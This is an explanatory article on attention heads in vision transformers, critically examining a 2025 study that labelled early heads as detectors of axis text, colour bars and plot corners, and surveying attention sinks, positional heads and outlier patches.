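# Monosemantic attention heads for features the model's task does not need

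## Attention heads and what it means for one to serve a task

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. For each position in the input, the head selects other positions and copies over a transformed version of the information there. A transformer runs many heads in parallel, and since about 2019 researchers have tried to establish what individual heads do. Some appear to respond to one recognisable thing, and in a few cases that thing has no evident connection with the model's task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) described heads that attended to axis text and colour bars in a model whose task was to locate a signal in spectrograms. Explaining why a network would contain such a head first requires knowing what a head computes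 and what it would mean for a head to be of no use.

### From a photograph to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which begins by cutting an image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a dog on grass, with a date stamp in the bottom right corner, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in 14 rows of 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts a vector called the CLS token (short for "classification") at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the picture and starts out identical for every image. It accumulates information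 from the patches layer by layer, and the model makes its prediction from the token's final state.

In the base-sized version of the model, the resulting 197 vectors pass through 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. In each layer, the heads move information between positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vectors, so a head in layer 8 no longer receives raw patches. By then, the vector at the position of the dog's ear may contain information that earlier heads brought in from the other side of the photograph.

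### Inside one head

Write X for the 197 vectors stacked as rows. A head multiplies X by three learned matrices to get queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V, each with 64 numbers per position (the model's 768 divided among 12 heads). It then computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = A V W_O

where d is 64 and W_O is a fourth learned matrix, which turns 64 numbers back into 768. The product QKᵀ gives a score to every pair of positions, according to how well the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total for its row, so that each row of A consists of positive weights that sum to 1. A is therefore a table of 197 by 197 attention weights. The row belonging to the CLS token holds the weight that the CLS token places on each patch, and colouring the patches by those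 weights produces an attention map.

In the formula, A determines which positions the head attends to, and V W_O determines what it passes on from them. Elhage and colleagues (2021), in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread, call the choice of positions "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it to the destination. For example, doubling every entry of W_O doubles the head's output but leaves its attention map unchanged. Setting W_O to zero also leaves the map unchanged, although the head then contributes nothing.

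An example with three patches shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the CLS token attends to the date stamp, the dog's ear and a piece of grass. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the vectors passed on have two numbers instead of 768.

| Patch | Score | Attention weight | Vector passed on (row of V W_O) | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date stamp | 3 | 0.844 | (0.1, 0) | 12.5% |
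| Dog's ear | 1 | 0.114 | (4, 2) | 84.4% |
| Grass | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 1) | 3.1% |

The output is the weighted sum of the three vectors, about (0.54, 0.27). The head mostly writes information about the ear, although its attention map is that of a date-stamp detector.

The last column follows a measure from *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026). If a is a patch's attention weight, v the vector the patch passes on and o the head's total output, the patch's contribution is a × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v). The second factor is the vector's length relative to the output's, and the third measures how closely their directions match. The contributions sum to 1, and a patch's contribution is negative when its vector points against the output.

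The example is exaggerated, but not absurdly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of these vectors in BERT, an early language model, and found that they typically lay within 22 per cent of a head's average. In the most variable head, however, the longest was some 13 times the shortest. The differences also affect what a model does. Cunningham and Cirone took four language models of seven to eight billion parameters and ranked the tokens (the pieces of text that play the role of patches) by several measures of importance. They then deleted the vectors that the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens passed on, and recorded how much the predictions worsened. Raw attention weight was the worst guide of the measures. The deletions excluded attention sinks, positions that draw heavy attention and supply little, so the result does not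 depend on those extreme cases. The figures may differ for image models, but the same arithmetic allows a token's or patch's attention weight to differ from its contribution.

### Features, and heads with one job or several

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a human can interpret and that the model's internal vectors encode. Edges, patches of fur and printed digits are examples. A monosemantic head responds to one feature, or does one job, across all inputs, while a polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs. *Successor Heads* (2023) gives a clear example of a polysemantic head in a language model, which both continues ordered sequences and completes acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation," continuing the sequence would favour "Second", while completing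 the acronym would favour "FLC".

Polysemantic heads seem to be the rule, at least in language models. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, a language model with the same number of layers and heads as the base vision transformer. They trained an auxiliary network to break the output of each attention layer into simpler components, then read through the ten components that each head was most responsible for. They judged at least 90 per cent of the heads polysemantic. They made this judgement by eye, but it concerned what the heads write, not only where they look. A claim that a head is monosemantic therefore runs against the usual finding, and it covers "all inputs", not only those that someone has plotted.

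The head may also be the wrong unit to count. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained replacement for a language model's attention layers, made of thousands of very simple heads that can each write in only one direction. About a quarter of these simple heads correspond to work spread over several of the original heads, so a job can be real and well defined without belonging to any one head.

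### Training, fine-tuning and ablation

Vision transformers usually learn in two stages. They are first pretrained on a large general dataset, such as the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for the primary task, the job the designers care about. In the procedure of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, fine-tuning replaces only the last part of the network, which turns the CLS token into a prediction. All 144 heads start fine-tuning with their pretrained weights, which training then adjusts.

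LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources but adjusts a model's weight matrices much less freely. It freezes a pretrained matrix W and learns a correction to it, so the model uses W′ = W + αLR, where α is a scaling factor, L is a tall thin matrix and R is a short wide one. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a correction of rank 8, training sets 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2 per cent as many. Bahador describes applying the correction to matrices such as those for queries and values. Correcting the query matrix can change which positions a head attends to, and correcting the value matrix can change what information it passes on.

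Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain that researchers ablate a head either by setting its output to zero or by replacing the output with its average over a dataset, the second of which is less likely to push the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Testing every head of the base model one at a time takes 144 evaluations. In Kadem and Zheng's view, attention maps suggest hypotheses and ablation is the way to test them. This is sensible, though ablation has failings of its own.

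### Uninformative, unused, unintended

An attention head can fail to serve the primary task in at least three ways, and showing each one requires a different kind of evidence.

First, the head's feature may be uninformative. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats, and the same camera stamped the date on every picture, with the dates spread evenly across both animals. The stamp then carries no information about the label. This is a fact about the dataset, so inspecting the model cannot establish it. A feature is uninformative only if it adds nothing either alone or in combination with the rest of the image. In a photograph of a fish beside a ruler, for example, the ruler's markings alone predict nothing about the fish's length, but they become informative once one knows where its nose and tail fall.

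A model may not use a feature even when it is informative. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer of 12 layers and 12 heads to count black shapes on a plain grid, which it learned to do without error. They then ran two tests on the vectors at the patches containing the shapes. They trained a simple classifier to recover the total count from those vectors alone, and they copied such a vector from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the model's answer changed. In the middle layers, the classifier did poorly, yet copying a vector from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the classifier recovered the count more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying the vectors did not change the answer.

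Part of this follows from the architecture, since the prediction comes from the CLS token and no information can move from a patch to the CLS token after the last attention layer. The experiment also concerns vectors at patches, not the outputs of particular heads, but a head's output may likewise contain a feature that no later layer uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes more generally between information that a network represents and information that its later computations use, and recommends removing or altering the information to find out whether it is used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that much research between 2016 and 2019 catalogued what classifiers could extract from a network's activity, and warn that what follows from the mere presence of information still needs careful thought.

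A feature can also predict the label well but be unintended. In the dogs and cats example, if the dog pictures came from a camera that prints the date and the cat pictures from one that does not, the date stamp identifies dogs about as reliably as anything else in the photograph. A model that relies on the stamp will score well until it meets a dog without one. Such reliance is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. People also use the word for the feature on which such a rule depends. The stamp is irrelevant here only in the sense that the designers did not want the model to use it. It still helps predict the labels in that dataset, which is what training rewards.

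Most disagreement about task-irrelevant heads comes from confusing these three. Suppose two people examine a head that attends to the stamp. One calls it irrelevant because dates have nothing to do with dogs. The other ablates it, sees accuracy fall, and calls it essential. They do not contradict each other, since one is talking about the designers' purpose and the other about the model's behaviour. A model trained on too few pictures may also change its answers with the date even though the stamp is uninformative. In other cases, the data may contain a shortcut that the model never uses.

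A head may seem to detect a feature the task does not need for several reasons. The attention map may be misleading, in which case the head does not detect the feature. The head may have learned this behaviour in pretraining and kept it through fine-tuning. Regularities in the fine-tuning dataset, such as an object that always appears in the same place, may produce or sharpen the pattern. The feature may also be a shortcut, in which case the head does help the model with the task. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same head.

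## The study that found text, colour-bar and corner heads

Bahador's March 2025 study examines the internals of a vision transformer that locates a signal called a chirp in spectrograms. A spectrogram plots a recording with time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and colour showing the strength of each frequency at each moment. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, a chirp is a narrow band whose frequency steadily rises or falls, so it appears as a slanted or curved line. Chirps can accompany epileptic seizures, so a program that finds them automatically could help doctors monitor patients.

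The model has to produce three numbers for each image: the time at which the chirp starts, its starting frequency and its ending frequency. The images are complete figures, so besides the spectrogram they contain axis labels, a title and a colour bar (the strip beside a plot that shows what its colours mean). Bahador wanted to see how the parts of the model would handle this extra material, and found heads in the first four layers that seemed to attend to little else.

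### The images and the training

*Chirp Localization via Fine-Tuned Transformer Model* describes how Bahador and Lankarany (2025) made the data and trained the model. They generated 100,000 spectrograms with a program that draws the path of a chirp across an empty grid of time and frequency cells, adds random noise, blurs the result slightly and saves it as an image. The chirp has a strength of 1 along its centre and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.3, so the chirp usually stands out well.

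In some chirps the frequency changes linearly with time, while in others it grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over equal stretches of time. On a project page, Bahador gives the label of one exponential chirp, which starts at 38.9 seconds and climbs from 14.6 to 36.8 hertz over the next 10.8 seconds. Halfway through, its frequency is √(14.6 × 36.8), or about 23.2 hertz, whereas a linear chirp between the same endpoints would be at 25.7 hertz.

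The model is a pretrained vision transformer with 12 layers. It receives each image at 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, and a small network turns the final state of the CLS token into the three predictions. Bahador and Lankarany trained on 80 per cent of the images and kept the rest for testing. They fine-tuned with LoRA, adding rank-8 corrections to the query and value matrices of every layer. They list the keys as an ordinary linear map without a correction, so the key matrices presumably kept their pretrained weights, which limits how far fine-tuning could change where a head attends. The corrections have 294,912 trainable parameters in total. If the rest of those layers stayed frozen, as is usual with LoRA, training adjusted the equivalent of about a third of one per cent of the layers' 85 million weights.

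The training loss was the mean squared error on labels rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so a model that predicted the average label for every image would have a loss of about 1. Over 15 passes through the training data, the loss on the test images stayed between 0.0347 and 0.0381. The model was therefore close to its final accuracy after the first pass. The correlation between predicted and true start times peaked at 0.9841 on the eleventh pass, which is consistent with the loss because it leaves 1 − 0.9841², or 3.2 per cent, of the variance unexplained.

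The two papers almost certainly concern the same model. Bahador's study lists the trained model, the dataset and the training code under the same titles as the companion paper. Bahador's *Vision Transformer (ViT) with LoRA for Spectrogram Regression*, the description published with the trained model, also lists the same three outputs and links to the same data, code and companion paper. However, the companion paper never mentions axes, titles or colour bars, which matter most here. Its description of the image generator ends with saving the spectrogram as an image. This does not contradict Bahador's study, because plotting software often saves the axes along with the picture.

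### Thirteen early heads

Bahador classifies 13 of the 48 heads in the first four layers as monosemantic but not relevant to the task.

| Layer | Head | What the head attends to, in Bahador's labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Text: axis labels, numbers and figure titles |
| 1 | 5 | Colour bar |
| 2 | 1 | Upper left inner corner |
| 2 | 4 | Left edge |
| 2 | 5 | Top edge |
| 2 | 12 | Right edge |
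| 3 | 4 | Top corner |
| 3 | 7 | Bottom outer left corner |
| 3 | 11 | Left inner corner |
| 4 | 2 | Lower part of the colour bar |
| 4 | 3 | Upper part of the colour bar |
| 4 | 5 | Labels of the bottom axis |
| 4 | 8 | Labels of the colour bar |

Three of the 13 heads attend to text, three to the colour bar or part of it, and seven to edges and corners. The descriptions become narrower in deeper layers. In layer 1, one head covers all the text in the figure and another covers the whole colour bar, whereas in layer 4 the two halves of the colour bar and its labels each have their own head. This could reflect a real division of labour, but 13 hand-picked heads are too few to establish it.

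The heads that attend to the chirp itself are mostly in deeper layers. Bahador found them in layer 4, which therefore contains both kinds of head, and in layers 6 to 11. He gives head 4 of layer 6 as a clear example, which concentrates its attention on the chirp's part of the spectrogram. Head 12 of the last layer spreads its attention over many parts of the figure, and Bahador classes it as polysemantic.

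Whether a head counts as monosemantic or polysemantic in this study depends on where it attends in the picture and on whether one word describes everything it attends to. Head 1 of layer 1 attends to titles, axis labels and numbers in different places, but it counts as monosemantic because the word "text" covers them all. A head that attended to the colour bar and the upper left corner would probably count as polysemantic, because no single word covers both. Scattered attention also doesn't show that a head has several functions. A head that estimated how noisy the whole image was would have only one function, but it would have to attend almost everywhere.

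### The ablation figures

Bahador also ablated heads and measured how much the model's loss rose. Removing a head raised the loss by an average of 0.11 per cent in layers 1 to 3 (standard deviation 0.09 percentage points) and 0.34 per cent in layer 6 (standard deviation 0.02 percentage points). Bahador concludes that the early heads are redundant or extract low-level features that matter little to the result, and that the deeper heads contribute more to the task.

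The difference between the layers may well be real, but both effects are tiny. If the loss before ablation was 0.0347, the best figure in the companion paper, the model's typical error was the square root of that, or 0.1863 standard deviations of the label. Removing an average head from layer 6 would increase the error to 0.1866, and removing one from the first three layers would increase it to 0.1864. The test loss differed by nearly 10 per cent between the best and worst passes of training, which is almost thirty times the effect on loss of removing an average head from layer 6.

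A small effect therefore does not distinguish the text and corner heads from the others. Nor is it enough to show that the text head is irrelevant, because removing the chirp heads in layer 6 also has little effect, even though they attend to the chirps the model has to locate.

The effects of removing single heads also cannot add up to the effect of removing them all. Even if removing each of the 144 heads raised the loss by 0.34 per cent, the total rise would be 49 per cent, to a loss of about 0.052. Removing all 144 at once would raise it to at least about 1, or 29 times the starting figure, because only attention can bring the CLS token information from the patches, and without it the model would give the same three answers every time. Removing heads one at a time misses nearly all of this effect, because the remaining heads carry the same information or compensate for the missing one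 (self-repair). The clear signal may also contribute, since many heads could help to locate a bright line on a faint background.

The averages are also too coarse to judge particular heads. Layers 1 to 3 have 36 heads, nine of which are in the table above, and the average of 0.11 per cent covers text heads, corner heads and heads of no known function alike. The standard deviation is almost as large as the average. A head two standard deviations above the average would have an effect of 0.29 per cent, nearly as large as that of a typical head in layer 6, and the average does not rule out that the text head is one of these. Neither average includes the four heads in layer 4.

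Bahador's two explanations also imply different results for removing a whole group of similar early heads. If the heads are redundant, removing one does little harm because others supply the same information, but removing the group should do much more. If they extract features of little importance, removing the group should also be nearly harmless. Single ablations can't distinguish the explanations because their effects are small in both cases.

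### What the attention maps leave out

Bahador labelled the heads by looking at their attention maps. This method is easy to follow and a sensible way to begin, but it doesn't measure how well a label fits. For the text head, a measure might be the share of its attention that falls on patches containing text, averaged over a few thousand images and compared with the share of the image those patches occupy. This could show whether the head is a strong text detector, a weak one, or one that only looked convincing in the images chosen for plotting.

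The maps can also hide large differences in how heads behave, because Bahador averaged each head's attention weights over the patches, leaving out the CLS token. Each map therefore shows how much attention each part of the figure receives from the average patch. A patch of axis text would look equally bright if all 196 patches gave it 5 per cent of their attention, or if ten patches gave it all of theirs and the other 186 gave it none. In the first case, the head would be spreading information from the text across the whole figure. In the second, it might only be passing information between neighbouring pieces of text.

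Leaving out the CLS token is a more serious omission, because the model computes its predictions from that token. A head could attend to axis text from the patches and to the chirp from the CLS token, and the averaged map would make it look like a text detector. The problem is milder for early heads. Information that a patch picks up in layer 1 has eleven more layers in which to reach the CLS token, so early attention between patches could plausibly matter later. For a head in layer 11, the CLS token's attention row is much more informative than the patches' rows.

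The patches are also large enough to make the map ambiguous. Each covers a fourteenth of the figure's width and height, so one at the lower left of the plot might contain a corner of the frame, a tick mark, a digit and some blank margin, and the map cannot show which of these the head responded to. Bahador's labels separate "inner" from "outer" corners and corners from axis labels, but a 14 by 14 grid is not always fine enough to support these distinctions. The head may even be responding to none of these things, because a head that always attends to the same patches will appear to detect whatever the figure has there.

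### Whether the model needs the axes

Bahador describes the features of these 13 heads as not directly relevant to the primary task. This seems right for the colour bar, since it shows how strong the signal is and the model does not have to predict strength. It is less clear for the axes and the frame. The model has to predict when the chirp starts in seconds, but the image shows a line that begins some distance from the left edge of the plot. Converting that distance to seconds requires knowing where the plot begins and how much time it covers.

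If every figure has the same layout and axes, the model can learn this conversion once, and the edges and tick labels carry no information about the chirp. But if the plot's position varies between images, a head that finds its left edge is useful. If some figures cover 60 seconds and others 120, the model needs the tick labels. In such cases, the two heads that attend to axis labels and the seven edge and corner heads could be part of how the model solves the task.

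The published descriptions of the data suggest that the axes are fixed but do not confirm it. Bahador and Lankarany place the start of the chirp in time cell (t₀ / T) × N, where t₀ is the start time, N is the number of time cells and T must be the length of the whole recording. They find the frequency cell in the same way, by dividing by a maximum frequency. Both T and the maximum frequency are written as constants, which suggests that all the images cover the same range. But the paper gives no values for them and does not explain how the program draws the axes. In *Dataset Card for Chirp Spectrograms*, Bahador reports sampling the chirps' parameters at random from physiologically relevant ranges but does not mention titles, tick labels or layout.

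It is therefore unclear whether the axis text and the layout vary between images. The numbers beside the colour bar could vary even if the axes do not, because the amount of noise differs between images and plotting programs often fit the colour scale to each picture. Looking through a few dozen of the 100,000 images would probably settle this. Any account of these heads should start there, because the answer determines whether "irrelevant" is the right word for the axis heads.

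### Comparisons the study did not make

Bahador did not examine the pretrained model before fine-tuning, so the study does not show when the 13 heads acquired their behaviour. Running the same spectrograms through the original weights would give a first answer. It would show whether head 1 of layer 1 already attended to the axis labels or began to do so only during training on chirps. The companion paper does not name the pretrained weights, so anyone making the comparison would first have to identify them from the code.

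All the maps in the study also come from figures with axes, text, a frame and a colour bar, so they don't show what a head does when its supposed feature is missing. Because the images are synthetic, the generator could easily save the same chirp with the same noise twice, once as a complete figure and once with only the labels blanked out. A head that responds to text should stop attending to the blanked squares in the second version, while one that responds to position should still attend to them. Comparing the model's loss on the two sets would also show whether its predictions depend on the labels.

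Moving the text would be even more informative. If the axis labels appeared at the top of the plot instead of the bottom, a text detector should respond to them there. It should also respond to the text in a photograph of a street sign if it detects text across all inputs. Bahador has released the trained model, the images and the generator, so other researchers could run all of these tests without training anything.

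## Why an attention map can suggest a feature detector that is not there

Bahador's labels, such as "text" and "colour bar", imply that each head attends to a place because of what the figure shows there. An attention map cannot establish this, because a head may attend to the same places whatever they contain. It may also attend to a patch but take almost no information from it, or take information about the rest of the image that earlier layers have put there. Or it may respond to the named feature but do another job on inputs outside the dataset. All of these behaviours occur in trained transformers, and researchers can test for each.

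### Attention that depends on position

A patch's vector also encodes its position, so a head's queries and keys can reflect where a patch is as well as what it shows. For example, a head can learn to match each patch with the one directly below it, whatever the image contains. Li, Wang and colleagues call this behaviour content-agnostic in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023).

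Researchers ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through a vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads and collected 144,000 tables of attention weights. From each table they kept only the strongest 1 per cent of the weights between patches. They then plotted the tables on a plane, with similar ones close together. For several heads in the lower layers, each head's tables formed a small cluster of their own, so its attention hardly changed from one photograph to the next. The tables from higher layers formed one large, disordered cloud because their patterns depended on the image.

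The content-agnostic heads mostly followed simple spatial rules. In the second layer, one head made each patch attend to its right-hand neighbour, and three others did the same for the neighbours below, left and above. Four heads in the third layer had similar patterns. Such heads can still be important. In one first-layer head, every patch attended to itself. When Li and colleagues removed that head, "macaw" dropped out of the model's top five guesses for a photograph of a macaw.

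Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, examined 20 vision transformers that differed in size, patch size and training method. In all of them, they found similar heads, which attended to a spot at a fixed distance and direction from the current patch. To make this pattern visible, they centred each patch's attention map on that patch and averaged the maps over 5,000 images. They argue that vision transformers need such heads because nothing else in the architecture registers that one feature lies directly above or beside another. The presence of the heads in every model supports this argument but does not prove it.

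Both studies mainly describe offsets from the attending patch and give much less detail on heads that always attend to one fixed place, such as a corner. But an offset can also produce a bright corner in a map that averages over all patches, as Bahador's maps do. Suppose each patch divides its attention equally between itself and its neighbours above, to the left, and diagonally up and to the left. A patch in the middle of the image then receives a quarter of the attention of four patches, or 1 in total. The patch in the upper left corner has none of these neighbours, so it gives all its attention to itself. It also receives half the attention of the patch to its right, half that of the patch below and a quarter that of the patch diagonally below, for a total of 2.25. The other patches along the top and left edges mostly receive 1.5. The averaged map therefore has a bright upper left corner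 and two fainter edges, even if the image is blank.

This calculation assumes that patches at the border divide their attention among the neighbours they have. Li and colleagues found a head that behaves differently. Each patch attends to the one beneath it, and the patches in the bottom row attend to the CLS token. An averaged map of this head would show a dark top row, because no patches above attend to it, and the other rows would be equally bright. The map would again show an edge that is not in the picture. These effects occur at the border of the image, while the frame of a plot lies a little further in. But the margin of a figure may be only one or two patches wide, so on a 14 by 14 grid these effects are easy to confuse with the frame.

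A head that responds to content can also be mistaken for one that responds to position. When Walmer and colleagues averaged the CLS token's attention over 5,000 photographs, the later layers of some models showed a bright blob in the middle. They attribute the blob to heads that follow the main object, which photographers tend to put in the centre. A dataset with a regular layout therefore makes it hard to tell the two kinds of head apart. The clustering method of Li and colleagues would not help with spectrograms if the plot frame is always in the same place, because a real frame detector, like a positional head, would produce the same map every time.

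Moving the frame would help separate a head's response to the frame from its response to position. Bahador's program could draw each figure with a wide blank margin, then draw it again with the whole plot shifted by 32 pixels. This is exactly two patches, so each patch's contents would reappear unchanged two patches further along. If a head responds only to position, its map should stay the same, and if it responds only to the frame, its map should shift with the plot. Many heads probably do some of each, so it would be best to measure how closely the new map matches both the original and a shifted copy of it.

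### Attention that transfers almost nothing

The attention weights in each row must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. When no position holds information the head can use, the weight often goes to an attention sink. If the value vector there is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing.

This follows from the formula for the output. At position i, a head produces the weighted sum

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

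where A_ij is the weight that position i places on position j, and v_j is the vector that position j passes on. Separating the sink s from the other positions gives

o_i = A_is v_s + Σ_{j≠s} A_ij v_j

Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, and no value vector is longer than V. The other positions then share a weight of at most ε, so together they add a vector no longer than εV. The length of the output therefore satisfies

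‖o_i‖ ≤ ‖v_s‖ + εV

If the sink's vector is short and nearly all the weight goes to it, both terms are small and so is the output.

In the earlier example, the date stamp received 84 per cent of the attention, and the head's output had a length of about 0.60, most of which came from the dog's ear. If the stamp's score rises from 3 to 8, it receives 99.9 per cent of the attention and the output shrinks to a length of about 0.10. The attention map looks even more like a date-stamp detector's, but the head contributes almost nothing to the model.

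Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a result in the other direction. If a head places at least 1 − ε of its attention on s and its output is no longer than δ, then

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

As ε and δ approach zero, the sink's value vector must also approach zero. A head that spreads its attention over several positions could also produce a small output if their long value vectors cancelled out. When nearly all the attention is on one position, the other vectors have too little weight to cancel that position's value vector, so that vector's length is a good test of whether the head is doing anything.

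Fesser and colleagues applied this test to the largest model of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The sinks fell into two groups. Those in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, which suggests that the heads were using them to do nothing. In deeper layers, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

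They then altered the value vectors to see how the model's final patch vectors changed. Setting the value of a low-value sink to zero made little difference. Giving it the value of an ordinary patch, or preventing the head from attending to it, had a much larger effect. The model therefore depended on the head being able to direct its attention somewhere that added little to its output. For broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero changed the final vectors substantially, but using the value of a sink in another image changed them far less. These heads write something that later layers use, but it is nearly the same for every image, so they are not detecting a feature of the particular image either.

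Another experiment supports the idea that heads use low-value sinks to switch themselves off. Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with a learned gate that could scale down the attention output directly. Low-value sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so this model's attention maps would not necessarily be easier to interpret.

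Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads contribute little in language models. Their paper, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compares 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models. Some use attention weights, and others use the length of the value vectors or of the head's output. For each input, they set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. On average, they could remove 12.2 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. When they chose heads only by how much attention the first token received, they could remove 4.6 per cent.

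This comparison slightly favours the higher figure, which comes from the best of 11 measures for each model, while the lower figure comes from a single measure. Still, one measure, the average length of a head's output compared with that of other heads in its layer, was the best in eight of the 14 models. Attention to the first token was the best in three models and did very badly in others. In one version of OLMo 2, attention to the first token identified 1.5 per cent of heads as removable, while output length identified 19.5 per cent.

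In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had more success with attention weights. They removed heads one at a time in three newer or similar models and found that those with the most attention on the first token had little effect on MMLU accuracy. They also removed many such heads together. In Gemma-3-4B, removing 12.5 per cent lowered average accuracy on eight tests only from 0.648 to 0.641, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, from 10.2 to 11.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 25 per cent raised perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6, so some of those heads were clearly contributing to the model's predictions. The two studies together suggest that heavy attention to the first token is often a sign of an inactive head, but that many inactive heads do not attend heavily to that token.

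In a language model, the first token is often a marker with no meaning of its own, so people are unlikely to mistake an attention sink there for a feature. In a vision transformer, the sink may be a patch that shows something recognisable. If a head's sink is a patch of axis text, the head would look like a text detector even when it is doing nothing.

For Bahador's 13 heads, the CLS token may be the more likely sink. Fesser and colleagues found that it was the main sink in the early layers of three large vision transformers, including one trained with CLIP, which matches images to captions, and that patches became the main sinks in later layers. An attention map drawn over the picture cannot show the CLS token. Suppose the patches give 95 per cent of their attention to it and most of the remaining 5 per cent to the axis labels. If the software rescales the colours to the brightest patch,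 the labels will look as bright as if they had received nearly all the attention.

To test for this, one could measure how much attention the CLS token receives, and compare the length of the head's output vector with those of other heads in its layer. One could then replace the value vectors at the axis labels with those from a blank part of the figure. If later layers hardly change, the head is passing on little information about the text. Using value vectors from different text would be a less reliable test, because a head might signal only that text is present, not what it says.

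### Patches that hold information about the whole image

Darcet and colleagues reported in 2024 that large vision transformers store information about the whole image in the vectors of a few patches, usually in uninformative areas such as a plain background. These vectors became unusually long, and the patches received so much attention that they appeared as isolated bright spots in attention maps.

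Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated these experiments on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They classed the 2 per cent of patches with the longest final vectors as outliers. They then trained simple classifiers that took the vector of a single patch and predicted either the patch's position or the category of the whole image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

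| Model | Position, ordinary patch | Position, outlier | Image category, ordinary patch | Image category, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

In DINOv2-G, the largest model, outliers held much less information about their own position than ordinary patches did, and much more about the image as a whole. The image category was also easier to predict from outliers than from ordinary patches in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. In DINOv2-S, which has no clear outliers, the longest vectors were hardly better than the others for predicting the category. The evidence that outliers hold less information about position is weaker outside DINOv2-G, and in OpenCLIP-B position was slightly easier to predict from outliers. However, in all four models it was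 harder to reconstruct a patch's own pixels from an outlier than from an ordinary patch.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also corrected two parts of the original account. Outliers also occur in smaller models, since OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the larger OpenCLIP-H. And in DINOv2-L, some patches drew a lot of attention even though their vectors were of ordinary length, so checking vector length will miss some misleading spots. The pattern also changes in models that process the image at several resolutions. In one of these, outliers were worse than ordinary patches at predicting the image category, but they revealed their position perfectly.

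In DINOv2-G, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary patches to lie in areas where neighbouring patches look alike. The margins of a scientific figure contain many such areas. A head that reads information stored in these patches could produce bright spots around the title or the axis labels, and an observer might mistake the head for a text detector.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to move the stored information. In OpenCLIP's base model, the outliers appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons seem to produce them. For each of these neurons, Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the activations everywhere else to zero. The long outlier vector then appeared at the chosen patch, and the CLS token's attention followed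 it. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The picture had not changed, so the attention clearly depended on the stored information.

The same experiment would show whether a head that seems to detect text is actually following stored information. If moving the outlier from the axis labels to an empty corner also moves the head's attention, the text did not attract that attention. If the attention stays on the labels, stored information does not explain it.

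The model uses the stored information. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons' activations to zero, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. When they instead moved the outliers to an extra token outside the picture, accuracy did not change. In a larger DINOv2 model, a classifier using only an outlier's vector identified the image category 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for a central patch and 85.6 per cent for the CLS token. A head that attends to an empty patch of background may therefore be reading some of the model's most useful information.

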